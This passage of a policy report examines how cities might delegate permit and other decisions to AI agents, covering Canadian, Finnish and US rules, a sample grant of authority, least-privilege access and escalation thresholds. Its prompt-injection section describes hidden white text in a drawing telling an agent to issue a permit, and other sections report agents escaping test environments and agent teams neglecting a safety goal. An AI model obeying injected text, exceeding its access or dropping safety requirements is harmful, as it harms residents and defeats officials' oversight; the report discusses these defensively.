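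Covilla would allow software to make some discretionary decisions alone where the choice rests on patterns or technical assessment, but not where the result could harm a person's rights or where officials have to weigh competing public goals. At a health authority that oversees fruit sellers, for example, software could choose which shops to inspect, but a person should decide whether to fine a seller for rotten fruit. Spanish law leaves room for this because, unlike the German rule, it does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation. Covilla also wants people to handle challenges, and would have judges examine off-the-shelf software, which many cities would be buying, more closely than software an agency had built for the purpose.

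The fruit-seller example is less harmless than Covilla suggests. If a model keeps sending inspectors to the same few streets, owners there will get more fines than equally careless owners elsewhere. No single visit would look wrong, so the city would have to look at the whole pattern of inspections to notice.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants cities to avoid such systems, especially where they affect people's lives and livelihoods. Its *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies* argues that although vendors promise efficiency, agencies overwhelmingly use the software to reduce access to essentials such as healthcare and unemployment assistance. It says the problem persists even with the best safeguards, citing Amsterdam's failed attempt to build a fair welfare model. It also says that some of the decisions cannot be remedied.

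One report about low-income people and one city's failure are not much evidence for AI Now's word "overwhelmingly", and AI Now does not compare the software's errors with those of officials. Its point about remedies is stronger, because better average results do little for someone harmed by a wrong decision that nobody can repair. For shelter placements, the city should therefore have to show that an agent is safe before using it. For $15 refunds, where mistakes can be repaired, it can learn from a trial.

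In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws on US administrative law to suggest delegating for specific, limited purposes and marking some areas as closed to delegation. Caputo writes about regulating AI, not city government, but a city could do the same by publishing a list of the decisions it will not give to an agent.

### Where governments have drawn the line

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal departments' automated decisions into four levels by their consequences, and a city could borrow this scale. Decisions have little impact at level I and moderate impact at level II, and at both levels the effects are likely to be short-term and reversible. Level III effects can be ongoing and hard to reverse, and level IV effects are often irreversible and permanent. Under the 2023 version, software may decide without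 direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, keeps that division but would also have people check quality at the lower levels, with the power to override the system.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* uses a questionnaire to determine a system's impact level. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions. A system that scores more than 50 percent of the risk points reaches level III.

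Adding up points this way can hide a serious problem. The 20 questions on impact, which cover reversibility as well as harm to rights and health, are worth at most 52 points. A system with the worst answers to all of them and no other risk points would score 31 percent, which is level II. That is an extreme case, because real systems would pick up points elsewhere. But strong precautions also take 15 percent off the score. A system with 95 risk points would drop from 56 percent to 48 percent and no longer require a human decision. A city that borrows the scale should let one very bad answer, such as irreversible harm, override the total score.

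Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that advises as well as software that decides. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes a tool that only summarizes a client's file for an officer deciding on eligibility, but excludes software that applies plain legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. The directive would probably cover an agent that interprets fence drawings, but probably not a program that compares two payment dates. The EU's AI Act instead lists high-risk uses, such as dispatching emergency services.

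Some US states now restrict what their cities can delegate to AI. Montana Legislature's *HB 178* (2025) covers both state and local government. Under one of its provisions, Montana Code Annotated's *2-21-104. Required review* (2025), a person in a responsible position must review any AI recommendation or decision that could affect someone's rights, duties or privileges, and must be able to reject or change it. A Montana city therefore could not leave fence permits entirely to an agent, and would lose much of the saving from delegating them. The provision doesn't specify whether the review must come before the decision takes effect. The law defines AI as based on machine learning, so it seems not to cover a simple program that compares dates.

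Texas has no such general requirement. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, in force since September 2025, defines a "heightened scrutiny" system as one intended to make, or be a controlling factor in, a decision that significantly affects access to a government service. A factor is controlling if it can alter the outcome, or if staff use the output without meaningful consideration. Preparing a file is exempt, but recommending who gets a shelter bed probably is not. Local governments must adopt the state's code of ethics and its minimum standards for these systems, review their use of them, and post notices. Only state agencies and their vendors must carry out impact assessments.

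City rules vary more, and several are still proposals. In November 2026, councilors in Somerville, Massachusetts, introduced a draft ordinance that would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions, as Cortez (2026) reported in *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use*. A ban by subject is easy for residents to understand, but what it covers depends on how its terms are defined. For example, "housing decisions" might or might not include placing someone in a shelter or searching for open beds.

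Cambridge, Massachusetts, tells staff never to rely on generative AI for decisions that affect residents without expert human review and approval. That would stop an agent from refunding even a $15 late fee by itself. Seattle's 2023 policy on generative AI requires an employee to review the output before the city uses it. San Francisco passed an ordinance in 2024 that requires a public inventory of the city's AI systems. The inventory helps residents find these systems, but the ordinance does not restrict what the systems decide.

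Portland, Oregon, is considering a broader measure. The Portland Focal's *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools* (2026) describes a proposal to pause new AI contracts and restrict the expansion of existing systems. The pause would stop the city from buying new AI tools, whether for late-fee refunds or shelter placements.

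## Writing the agent's authority and enforcing it in software

If the hypothetical permit desk chooses plain fence permits as the first decision its agent will make alone, someone has to write a grant of authority. This document states which decisions the agent may make, within what limits, for how long, and under which official. Cities set similar limits for employees in job descriptions and signing limits, but they can leave a lot out. A new plan reviewer knows she shouldn't edit the zoning map, even if nobody has told her. For an agent, the city has to put such prohibitions in writing, and where the stakes are high, it should also use software to block the prohibited actions.

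The grant of authority also determines who is responsible. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) points out that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and sanctioned, while an agent's approval makes no one responsible unless the organization has assigned that responsibility to someone.

### What to put in the grant

A grant needs at least nine things:

1. The class of cases, described so that two clerks would sort the same files into it. "Residential fences" is too loose, since it includes historic districts and pool enclosures.
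2. The outcomes the agent may reach. An agent can have the power to approve without the power to refuse.
3. The rules it applies, with a version number and the name of whoever may change them.
4. Limits on money and volume. A daily cap on approvals limits the harm from a fault that nobody notices until the next morning.
5. The data and systems the agent may use, with separate lists for what it may read and what it may change.
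6. The accountable official, who is a named employee, and a substitute.
7. An expiry date, so that the city has to decide again whether it wants the arrangement.
8. Who can revoke the grant, how, and what happens to unfinished cases.
9. What staff report about the agent's work, to whom and how often.

### Finland's deployment decisions

Finnish law comes close to requiring such a document. In 2019, Finland's parliamentary ombudsman found that the tax authority had been issuing automated decisions with no legal basis. General rules on automated decisions by municipalities and state agencies took effect on 1 May 2023. The main ones are in chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, 2003). Under section 53e, an authority may let software conclude a case without a person's approval only if nothing in the case needs case-by-case consideration or an official has already considered the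 parts that do. For example, the official could decide that a fence suits a historic street and leave the system to check its height and issue the permit. Outside tax and customs, requests to correct a decision must go to a person.

The software has to follow "processing rules" that a person writes in advance. A companion act, Finlands författningssamling's *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (2023), requires the rules to show how the authority avoids discrimination, establishes the facts, hears the person concerned and gives reasons. Someone has to check that the rules are lawful and approve them. The authority also names people responsible for quality before launch and for monitoring and errors afterwards.

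The authority then makes a deployment decision, which states the legal grounds, the documents it is based on, the planned start date, the person who made it and a contact for questions. The authority publishes this decision on its website and must make a new one for any change that requires a fresh assessment. For at least five years after each case, it must be able to show which rules the system applied and where a person took part.

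KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) is a deployment decision that a city could use as a model. It covers the statements that Finland's employment services issue when someone starts or stops looking for work, which benefit payers rely on. It names the unit head who presented it and the director who approved it. The processing rules determine which cases leave the automated process. Any statement a jobseeker volunteers goes to an official, and a case may also go to one if the jobseeker's information conflicts with the authority's records.

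The KEHA Centre cites the government's explanation that a case qualifies if the answer follows directly from the law and the facts, or if the law leaves a lot of room for interpretation but the authority has always decided that type of case the same way. The second condition goes further than the German rule, which excludes any margin of judgment, and it relies on the settled practice having been right.

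Finland's Legal Register Centre makes a separate deployment decision for each kind of matter it automates, according to Oikeusrekisterikeskus' *Automated decision-making*. A city should likewise write a separate grant of authority for each kind of decision, even if one agent handles several.

Neither the Finnish act nor the KEHA decision sets an expiry date or a cap on the number of cases. Omitting these limits is reasonable for a fixed-rule program, but a model update can change how an AI agent behaves, so a city using an agent needs both.

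### Why Finland keeps learning AI out

Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, does not use learning AI to make automated decisions, and the KEHA Centre has the same policy. *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (Oikeusministeriö, 2025), a justice ministry order setting up a study, explains that the 2023 legislation permits automation based on fixed rules. The prevailing reading in practice is that a more or less autonomous AI system may not decide a case.

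An agent built on a language model would almost certainly fall on the wrong side of that line. Its instructions don't settle how the model will read a drawing, even though a person wrote them in advance. Five years later, the authority could show which instructions the agent had, but not that they produced the outcome.

Software may still help officials decide. At PRH, the patent and registration office, software drafts some decisions, and an officer verifies and finalizes them. This does not count as automated decision-making under the law.

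The exclusion may not last, because Finland's government has promised to allow automated decisions made with AI. The study by the Ministry of Justice (Oikeusministeriö) runs until the end of 2027, with an interim report due by the end of 2026. The ministry noted that in an earlier project, authorities had not yet raised many concrete needs for AI in their decisions. The Finnish Government's bill *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026) would allow AI in automated advice from January 2027 without changing the rules for decisions. Lawmakers had kept most AI out of advice in 2023 partly because they could not decide which official would be liable for it.

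American cities don't have to follow any of this, but they could borrow a division of labor from it. The agent reads the drawing and fills in the fence's height and position. A fixed-rule program then compares these with the ordinance and issues the permit or holds it back. This limits the agent's errors to the facts. A reviewer can check a height against a drawing in a minute, which is much easier than working out why an agent classified a fence as compliant. In Finland, an official would probably still have to confirm the height.

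### Permissions instead of instructions

An instruction such as "never approve a fence above six feet" is part of the model's input, along with the rest of the case. Models usually follow such instructions, but nothing forces them to. If the permit system rejects any approval with a recorded height above six feet, the agent cannot issue that permit, whatever the model outputs. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that instructions alone cannot reliably protect an agent with powerful tools. They want the surrounding system to grant only the access each task requires, which security engineers call least privilege.

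The fence agent needs its own login. If it used a reviewer's, the records would not show which of them had acted, and staff could not lock the agent out without locking her out too. The login should let the agent read the parcel map but change only the application it is working on. Ordinary code should count the approvals and block any beyond the cap, because a model can lose count. The agent also must not be able to edit its instructions, its permissions, the rule sheet or the record of its actions. Otherwise it could expand its own authority or erase evidence of what it had done.

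When an agent passes work to another agent, it should not pass on more authority than it has. An agent that may read one application can let a second agent read the drawing in it, but cannot give that agent access to the neighbor's file. Ibrahim and Li list six types of delegation, and the invented desk could use all but the first.

| Type | What it means | At the invented permit desk |
|---|---|---|
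| Full | The agent can do whatever the person can | Unsuitable, since the agent would have all of a reviewer's powers |
| Scoped | The agent gets only some of the person's actions or records | Fence applications only |
| Conditional | The authority works only in stated circumstances | Only while the fee records are online |
| Depth-bounded | The agent may pass work on a fixed number of times | Once, to an agent that reads drawings |
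| Temporal | The authority has a start or end date | Six months |
| Group | Several people must agree | The building official and the head of IT both sign |

Many systems give software a token, a digital pass whose contents stay the same until it expires. Ibrahim and Li would instead check every request against a live record of who has delegated what. If the reviewer who delegated access to the agent loses access to the fence files, the agent loses it too. They proved that the design has this kind of property and timed it on artificial data, but their results don't show how well it would work with a city's twenty-year-old permit software.

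They also think it is more practical to limit which records an agent can reach than to list every action it may take, since agents can come up with actions nobody foresaw. A permit desk should do both, because its software offers only a few actions and adding a note to a file is very different from issuing a permit.

### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a formal definition of the area in which an agent may act alone. They call it the delegation envelope. Without their time subscripts, it is:

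D(K) = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

Here A is the set of actions available to the agent, a is one of those actions, K is the written terms for the task, and ∧ means "and". The Greek letters are four tests. An action passes σ if it fits the task, ε if it rests on acceptable evidence, π if the agent followed a permitted method, and ι if the agent has the authority to take it. The envelope contains every action that passes all four. The agent has to ask at the boundary of the envelope, and outside it must escalate (pass the case to a person) or do nothing.

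Suppose the fence agent is about to approve a five-foot fence. The action passes σ if the resident has applied for a permit, not merely asked whether she needs one. It passes ε if the parcel record is current, π if the agent has run the height and lot-line checks, and ι if the grant covers this lot and the agent has not reached its daily cap. If the agent used last year's zoning map, the approval is outside the envelope even if the fence is legal. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent that rebooks business trips may act alone on domestic flights in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200.

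Often nobody can be certain that an action passes. A second version of the definition therefore admits an action if:

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is the seriousness of the action, and α is the confidence it requires, which never falls as seriousness rises. If an action has a 99 percent chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only a 96 percent chance of passing all four. Out of 1,000 fence approvals, about 39 would then fail at least one test. A city should estimate these probabilities from cases that staff have rechecked rather than rely on the model's stated confidence, because Dykstra notes that the confidence AI systems express is only weakly related to how reliable they are.

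Armesto and Kolb also show that making any of the tests stricter can only shrink the envelope, as long as nobody adds tools or roles at the same time. A city could therefore let a supervisor tighten a grant immediately but require the full procedure for a change that also gives the agent a new tool.

Another result is that steps that are each allowed can be forbidden in combination. An employee may be allowed to draft a payment or approve one, but not to do both for the same payment. At the permit desk, an owner might get a permit for a four-foot retaining wall and apply a week later for a six-foot fence on top of it. Each looks fine alone, but together they make a ten-foot barrier, which the agent will miss unless it has to check for other permits on the same lot.

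The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Both authors are executives at a company that develops this kind of software. Its four tests still make a good checklist, even for a city that never calculates a probability. The city cannot use them to judge whether its rules are good, because an agent that follows a bad rule stays inside the envelope.

### Instructions hidden in an application

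An agent at a permit counter has to read documents from people who want something from it. This is dangerous because its language model receives the task and the outside documents together, and may follow instructions in the documents as if its user had given them, according to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026). This problem, called prompt injection, is ranked as the leading risk for applications built on language models by OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, according to *Authority Is Not a String* (2026).

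A contractor could, for example, write in white type on a drawing's white background that a supervisor has already approved the height and the agent should issue the permit. A human reviewer would not see the text. The contractor isn't authorized to change a permit record, but the agent is, so an agent that follows the hidden instruction uses its authority on the contractor's behalf. Computer scientists call this the confused-deputy problem.

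Developers can mark outside text as untrusted, train models to ignore instructions in it, or scan it for suspicious wording. These measures help, but *Twin Agent* (2026) warns that determined attackers can adapt to them. It is safer to separate reading from acting. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes one such design, in which a planner fixes the steps before the model reads any outside content, and a monitor then blocks every action that is not in the plan. This design suits fence applications well because their steps hardly vary. The model that reads the drawing needs no tools and can return just a few fields, such as a number for the height, which can't carry an instruction to email the parcel database to a stranger.

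Hidden text in a drawing might still get the model to report five feet for a nine-foot fence, and the fixed-rule program would then approve it. No permission setting prevents this. The daily cap and the narrow class of cases limit the damage, and staff may catch the error when they decide a random sample of cases again for the audit. Applicants could always lie on the form, but a trick that works on one drawing will probably work on many others.

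*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) observes that systems which enforce limits outside the model need a specification that someone has already written, and asks where that specification comes from. A city can take it from the agent's grant of authority, if the grant is precise enough for a programmer to turn into checks.

### Access that nobody noticed

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and entered other organizations' systems. Planetizen's *When AI goes rogue*, an article for city planners, finds that each case involved an agent with a goal, access that nobody realized it had, and too little oversight. In some of the tests, the agent's instructions described it as offline when it was connected to the internet.

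These were mostly cybersecurity tests, so they reveal little about how often a permit agent would exceed its authority. But a permit office can easily make the same mistake about access, especially with old software whose accounts have more rights than staff remember. Planetizen predicts that in a planning office, the result would be a wrongly sent email or a wrongly changed permit record. Before launch, IT staff can log in with the agent's credentials and confirm that they cannot open the payroll, edit a closed permit or reach an outside website.

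### When several agents share the work

A city might give intake, zoning checks and letters to separate agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that a team of agents can act less safely than one agent running on the same model. In one experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

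One experiment compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders. With the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught a share of the sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, and when they saw a problem outside their own part, they were more likely to ignore it or explain it away. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder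 the safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program.

Srinivasan and colleagues designed the tasks to force a conflict between goals, and all five models came from Anthropic. The agents were also writing software, not deciding cases. The size of the gap was hard to predict, because the model with the largest gap on the sepsis task had the smallest on another. A city that has tested one agent therefore can't assume that a team of agents will behave as well as that one did.

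The desk hardly needs a team of agents for fence permits. If it uses one, the grant of authority should name the agent that checks the complete case before approval and a single human official who answers for all the agents.

### A one-page grant for the permit desk

The grant below is for the hypothetical desk, and its names, dates and figures are invented. It assumes that state law allows the delegation and that the council has authorized it by ordinance.

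Grant of authority no. 1: plain residential fences

1. The agent may decide applications for back-yard fences on single-family lots outside historic districts. Corner lots, pool enclosures and fences on retaining walls go to staff.
2. The agent may approve an application or pass it to a reviewer. It may not refuse one, attach conditions, grant an exception or revoke a permit.
3. The agent records the facts, and the permit system applies rule sheet 1.0. The fence must be no more than six feet high and inside the applicant's lot lines. The applicant must have paid the fee, and the lot must have no other fence or wall permit from the past year. Only the building official may change the sheet.
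4. The permit system stops the agent after 10 approvals in a day or 500 under this grant. Projects worth more than $15,000 go to staff. The agent may not collect, waive or refund money.
5. The agent has its own login. It may read the parcel map, the zoning map, the permit and fee records, and the file in front of it. It may change only that file's facts, status and notes, and may send only the standard approval letter, to the applicant's address on file. It has no access to the web.
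6. The agent may give a drawing to one document-reading agent, which has no tools, returns only the facts on the rule sheet and may not pass the work on.
7. A reviewer takes over if a fact is missing or contradictory, if anyone objects or asks for an exception, or if a document contains instructions to the agent.
8. Ruth Hagen, deputy building official, answers for the agent's decisions. Paul Adeyemi is her substitute. When neither is at work, the agent only prepares files.
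9. Ms. Hagen reports to the building official every month on approvals, cases passed to staff, complaints, and errors in the audit sample. The city keeps the agent's record of actions and every version of the rule sheet for five years.
10. A new model version, tool or vendor suspends this grant until the building official signs it again.
11. The grant runs from February 1 to July 31, 2027, and does not renew itself. The building official, Ms. Hagen or the IT duty officer may end it at any time by disabling the login. Unfinished cases then go to staff.

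The desk expects about 1,000 plain fence applications a year, or four each working day, so a cap of 10 approvals a day leaves room for a busy spring. If all 10 approvals in a day were wrong, at $2,000 each, they would cost $20,000.

The permit system can enforce the caps, the height limit and the end date automatically. Clause 9 works only if the building official reads the reports. Clause 10 depends on a contract that requires the vendor to announce every model update, because the city may not otherwise notice one.

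## Deciding when a person must take over, and making that review count

The invented fence grant specifies when the agent should pass an application to a reviewer. This protects residents only if the agent passes on the right cases and the reviewer notices what is wrong with them. Many laws are based on the assumption that the reviewer will notice, which research only partly supports.

### Six triggers for escalation

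An agent should pass on a case when any of these is true:

1. The case is outside the grant. A corner lot goes to staff even if the agent could have handled it correctly.
2. A fact is missing, or two sources conflict. The form might say five feet and the drawing seven.
3. The rule does not fit. An ordinance on fences may not settle whether a row of tall steel planters is a fence.
4. The outcome would be adverse, meaning that it goes against the person concerned, as a refusal, a fine or a cut does.
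5. The person concerned asks for a human, with or without a reason.
6. The case falls in a random share that always goes to staff.

The one-page fence grant doesn't send a random share of cases to a person for review, and it includes no general right to ask for a person, so the desk would have to add both.

Ordinary code can enforce most of the list. The permit system can look up which lots are on corners, block every outcome except approval, and draw the random share before the agent starts. A conflict between the form and the drawing is harder to catch, because the model has to read both correctly. A rule that does not fit is even harder to catch, because only the model can detect it.

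*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes the same weakness in AI systems that grade other medical AI. A system cannot pass on an error it has missed, so people also need to review a random share of the cases it did not flag. If staff at the permit desk find mistakes in that share, the other triggers are missing cases that need review. The random share differs from an audit sample, which staff draw from cases the agent has already decided.

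A right to request human review cannot replace the automatic trigger for adverse decisions. Green (2021) objects in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such a right puts the burden on people a decision has already harmed. Many of them lack the knowledge or means to use it.

### Approving without the power to refuse

The fence agent may approve applications but not refuse them, so it may delay an applicant but cannot turn her down by mistake. If an application is refused, the city will usually owe the applicant reasons and a way to challenge them. She has little reason to want a hearing after a correct approval, because she got what she asked for.

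Once the agent approves every case it can, reviewers may start to treat each remaining case as a likely refusal. The file should therefore state the open question, such as "the drawing gives two heights", without predicting an outcome. The city should also check whose cases the agent escalates. If owners in poorer neighborhoods submit more hand-drawn plans, and the agent escalates those more often, those owners will wait longer for permits even though nobody intended it.

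Approval is more dangerous than refusal when an error would hurt someone other than the applicant. A wrongly approved pool fence could let a neighbor's child reach the water, while a wrong refusal delays the owner by some weeks. A demolition permit for a protected building is similar because demolition can't be undone. For these decisions, the city should reverse the arrangement so that the agent may hold an application and ask for missing documents, but only a person may approve it.

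### When a review is worth its cost

Many cases will fit the grant and look routine, but the agent is more likely to get some of them wrong than others. A city can work out which ones justify a reviewer's time. Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong, C the cost of a wrong decision, r the cost of a review, and d the share of errors that the review catches.

If the agent decides alone, the expected cost of error is pC. If a person reviews the case first, the city pays r, and the errors she misses still cost p(1 − d)C. Review is the cheaper choice when:

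r + p(1 − d)C < pC

Subtracting p(1 − d)C from both sides gives the rule for escalating:

pdC > r, which is the same as p > r / (dC)

At the invented desk, C is $2,000 and r is $40. If a review catches every error, the threshold is 2 percent. If it catches half of them, the threshold is 4 percent, because each review prevents half as much loss on average. The desk would then let the agent decide a case with a 3 percent chance of error, at an expected loss of $60. An official who dislikes that result should improve the reviews before making them more frequent.

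DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a version of this rule for a review that catches every error. An agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is above 1 − r/C, which is 98 percent at the desk. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) covers AI agents that can call on a more capable one, and its formula also counts errors the reviewer introduces. At the last step of a task, the agent should escalate if its chance of being right is below the reviewer's chance minus r/C. If the reviewer is right 99 percent of the time, the desk's agent would escalate below 97 percent, so the threshold for p would rise from 2 percent to 3 percent.

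The desk can sort cases into groups and measure how often the agent is wrong in each, so it doesn't need a separate probability for every case. Suppose that 800 of its 1,000 plain fence applications include a scaled drawing and 200 have only a hand sketch. The agent is wrong on 1 percent of the applications with scaled drawings and 6 percent of those with sketches, and a review catches half the errors. Reviewing the applications with sketches would cost $8,000 and prevent six wrong approvals, a benefit of $12,000. Reviewing those with scaled drawings would cost $32,000 and prevent four, a benefit of $8,000.

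### Where the formula fails

The result depends on whose losses C includes. A wrong refusal may cost the city nothing, so an analyst who counted only the city's money would never escalate one. C has to include the resident's loss, and some losses, such as a night outdoors for someone wrongly turned away from a shelter, can't sensibly be priced. Where the law requires a person to review the decision, as it often does in Montana, the calculation is irrelevant.

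Safety decisions raise a different problem because rare disasters are easy to miss in an average. Suppose that one wrong pool-fence approval in 1,000 leads to a drowning and a $10 million claim. That adds $10,000 to the average cost of an error and lowers the threshold to about 0.3 percent if reviews catch every error. To be 95 percent confident that the agent's error rate was below that, staff would have to check about 900 approvals and find no mistakes. Few desks see that many pool fences in a year, so it is simpler to send them all to a person.

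The formula also needs a reliable value for p. The easiest source is the agent, since a language model will give a confidence figure when asked. The figure is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning it is right in about 95 percent of the cases where it reports 95 percent confidence.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real human decisions, including whether a lender approved a loan and whether people labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic. Each model made a prediction, then chose to act on it or escalate. In some runs, the researchers told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that type of case. They compared each model's choices with and without this information to infer the accuracy those choices implied. The implied accuracy was too high in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and case type. Each model's average implied accuracy was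 between 76 and 97 percent, while actual accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent.

An accurate average can also hide large errors on specific types of case. GPT-5-mini's assumed accuracy averaged 80 percent, close to its actual 78 percent, but it was 38 percentage points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of Wikipedia comment.

The models also differed in how much risk they took. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its predictions were about 53 percent accurate, little better than a coin toss. GPT-5-nano, from the same company, did so at 91 percent. Neither size nor design predicted these differences. A city that changed models could overwhelm its reviewers or leave them with almost nothing to do, even if the instructions stayed the same.

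GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7 to 87.1 percent when the researchers told it that an error was four times as bad as an escalation and let it reason for longer. Extra training raised a small Qwen model's share to nearly 100 percent, but only when it received the accuracy figure. Without the figure, it produced made-up ones and scored about 84 percent.

Most of these models were small or already dated, and predicting a lender's decision is different from applying a fence rule. Newer models may be better calibrated, but measured error rates are still a safer basis for the threshold than an agent's stated confidence. If the city relies on an agent whose stated confidence is five points too high, the agent will decide some cases without review despite a 7 percent chance of error. Each of those cases saves the city a $40 review but costs it $140 in expected errors.

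### Who does the reviewing

Suppose the invented desk eventually uses agents for all 6,000 applications, and the triggers send 1,500 of those applications to staff. At 40 minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours a year, a little more than half of one full-time job, and cost $60,000.

The real figure would probably be higher, because the agent keeps the easy cases and the reviewer's cases will take longer than the old average. At an hour each, they would need 1,500 hours. Applications also increase in the spring. The desk would escalate about six cases on an average working day, but twelve a day in a busy month would fill eight hours even at 40 minutes each. The desk needs a second trained reviewer for those months and for days when the first is away.

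Many governments would struggle to find experienced reviewers. Shorey (2025) reports in *AI and Government Workers* that the number of applicants for government jobs halved between 2021 and 2022, and that state and local governments had twice as many job openings as hires in November 2023. Officials often want automation because of such shortages, but the cases it leaves for people need experienced staff.

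Shorey describes how Indiana replaced caseworkers' interviews for Medicaid and food aid with online forms and a call center. The center's new employees lacked the experience for complex cases and could not keep up with the documents. Denials rose by 50 percent, and the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes. Many burned out and left. A city could cause the same trouble by cutting its reviewers as soon as an AI agent starts work, though Indiana's system was not an AI agent.

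Every escalated case also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. The application should stay pending while the alert moves up, for example to a substitute after two working days and to the building official after five. The agent should not treat silence as approval, and it should not refuse the application automatically, because that would be an adverse decision that no person had made. The applicant should hear that her case is waiting and who has it.

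Some state laws treat certain applications as approved once a city misses its deadline. Alerts to reviewers have to leave enough time for a review before the deadline, or the city will end up approving cases that the agent was not allowed to approve. Emergency calls cannot wait in a queue, so a dispatch center has to choose a safe default in advance.

A long queue will tempt managers to loosen the triggers. Only an official with the power to change the grant should be able to loosen them, and she should do it in writing.

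### What the reviewer needs to see

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how a decision can go wrong even when everyone involved does competent work. Doubts and assumptions drop out as one summary replaces another, until the person who signs can no longer see what the conclusion depends on. Hill's argument is theoretical, but the same thing could happen at a permit desk. An agent might read a smudged number as either five or eight feet, record five, and escalate the case because the fee is missing. The reviewer would then sort out the fee and sign without knowing that the measurement was in doubt.

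An escalated file should therefore contain the original documents, the rule, the reason for the escalation, and each fact with a link to the page it came from. If the agent was unsure of a fact, the file should show the alternatives. A longer explanation is not necessarily better. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely on AI too much, and they help mainly when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone.

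### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. They may follow bad advice, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that most research contradicted their shared assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, frequently to detain people the tool had recommended releasing. Green concluded that these policies create a false sense of security and let agencies shift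 blame for bad software onto front-line staff.

AI can mislead experts too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, who gave people pretrial case files with or without a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it made racial disparities in those decisions wider.

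People may also defer selectively. Participants asked to weigh a prediction of a teacher's performance against contrary evidence did not generally defer to an algorithm. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. A permit desk should therefore check which applicants benefit when reviewers overrule the agent.

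The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, staff had used a tool that scored each call's risk from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases were labelled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. A software fault then made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study whether staff noticed the errors.

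Staff spotted mistaken scores to a fair extent. They chose to investigate 66 percent of all the cases labeled mandatory, but 57 percent of those labeled that way by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest.

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it probably helped that staff had learned the job before the tool existed, and that they could still hear the caller's account and open the original records, which were often correct when the tool's inputs were not. The study covered past decisions, so it could not test either explanation. It also compared staff decisions with the score the tool should have displayed, which does not establish which children were in danger. Staff still investigated more than half of the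 cases with a mistaken label.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score beside each of 19,545 applications. Each score came from one of two models, chosen at random. The models were similarly accurate but put more than 70 percent of the applicants in different score bands. A more favorable score barely changed an applicant's chance of admission.

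These officers were plainly not copying the machine's score. But the university used the score as one input among many and set no cutoff, which is very different from giving an official a finished permit to sign. Admissions decisions also have no correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether officers recognized a bad score.

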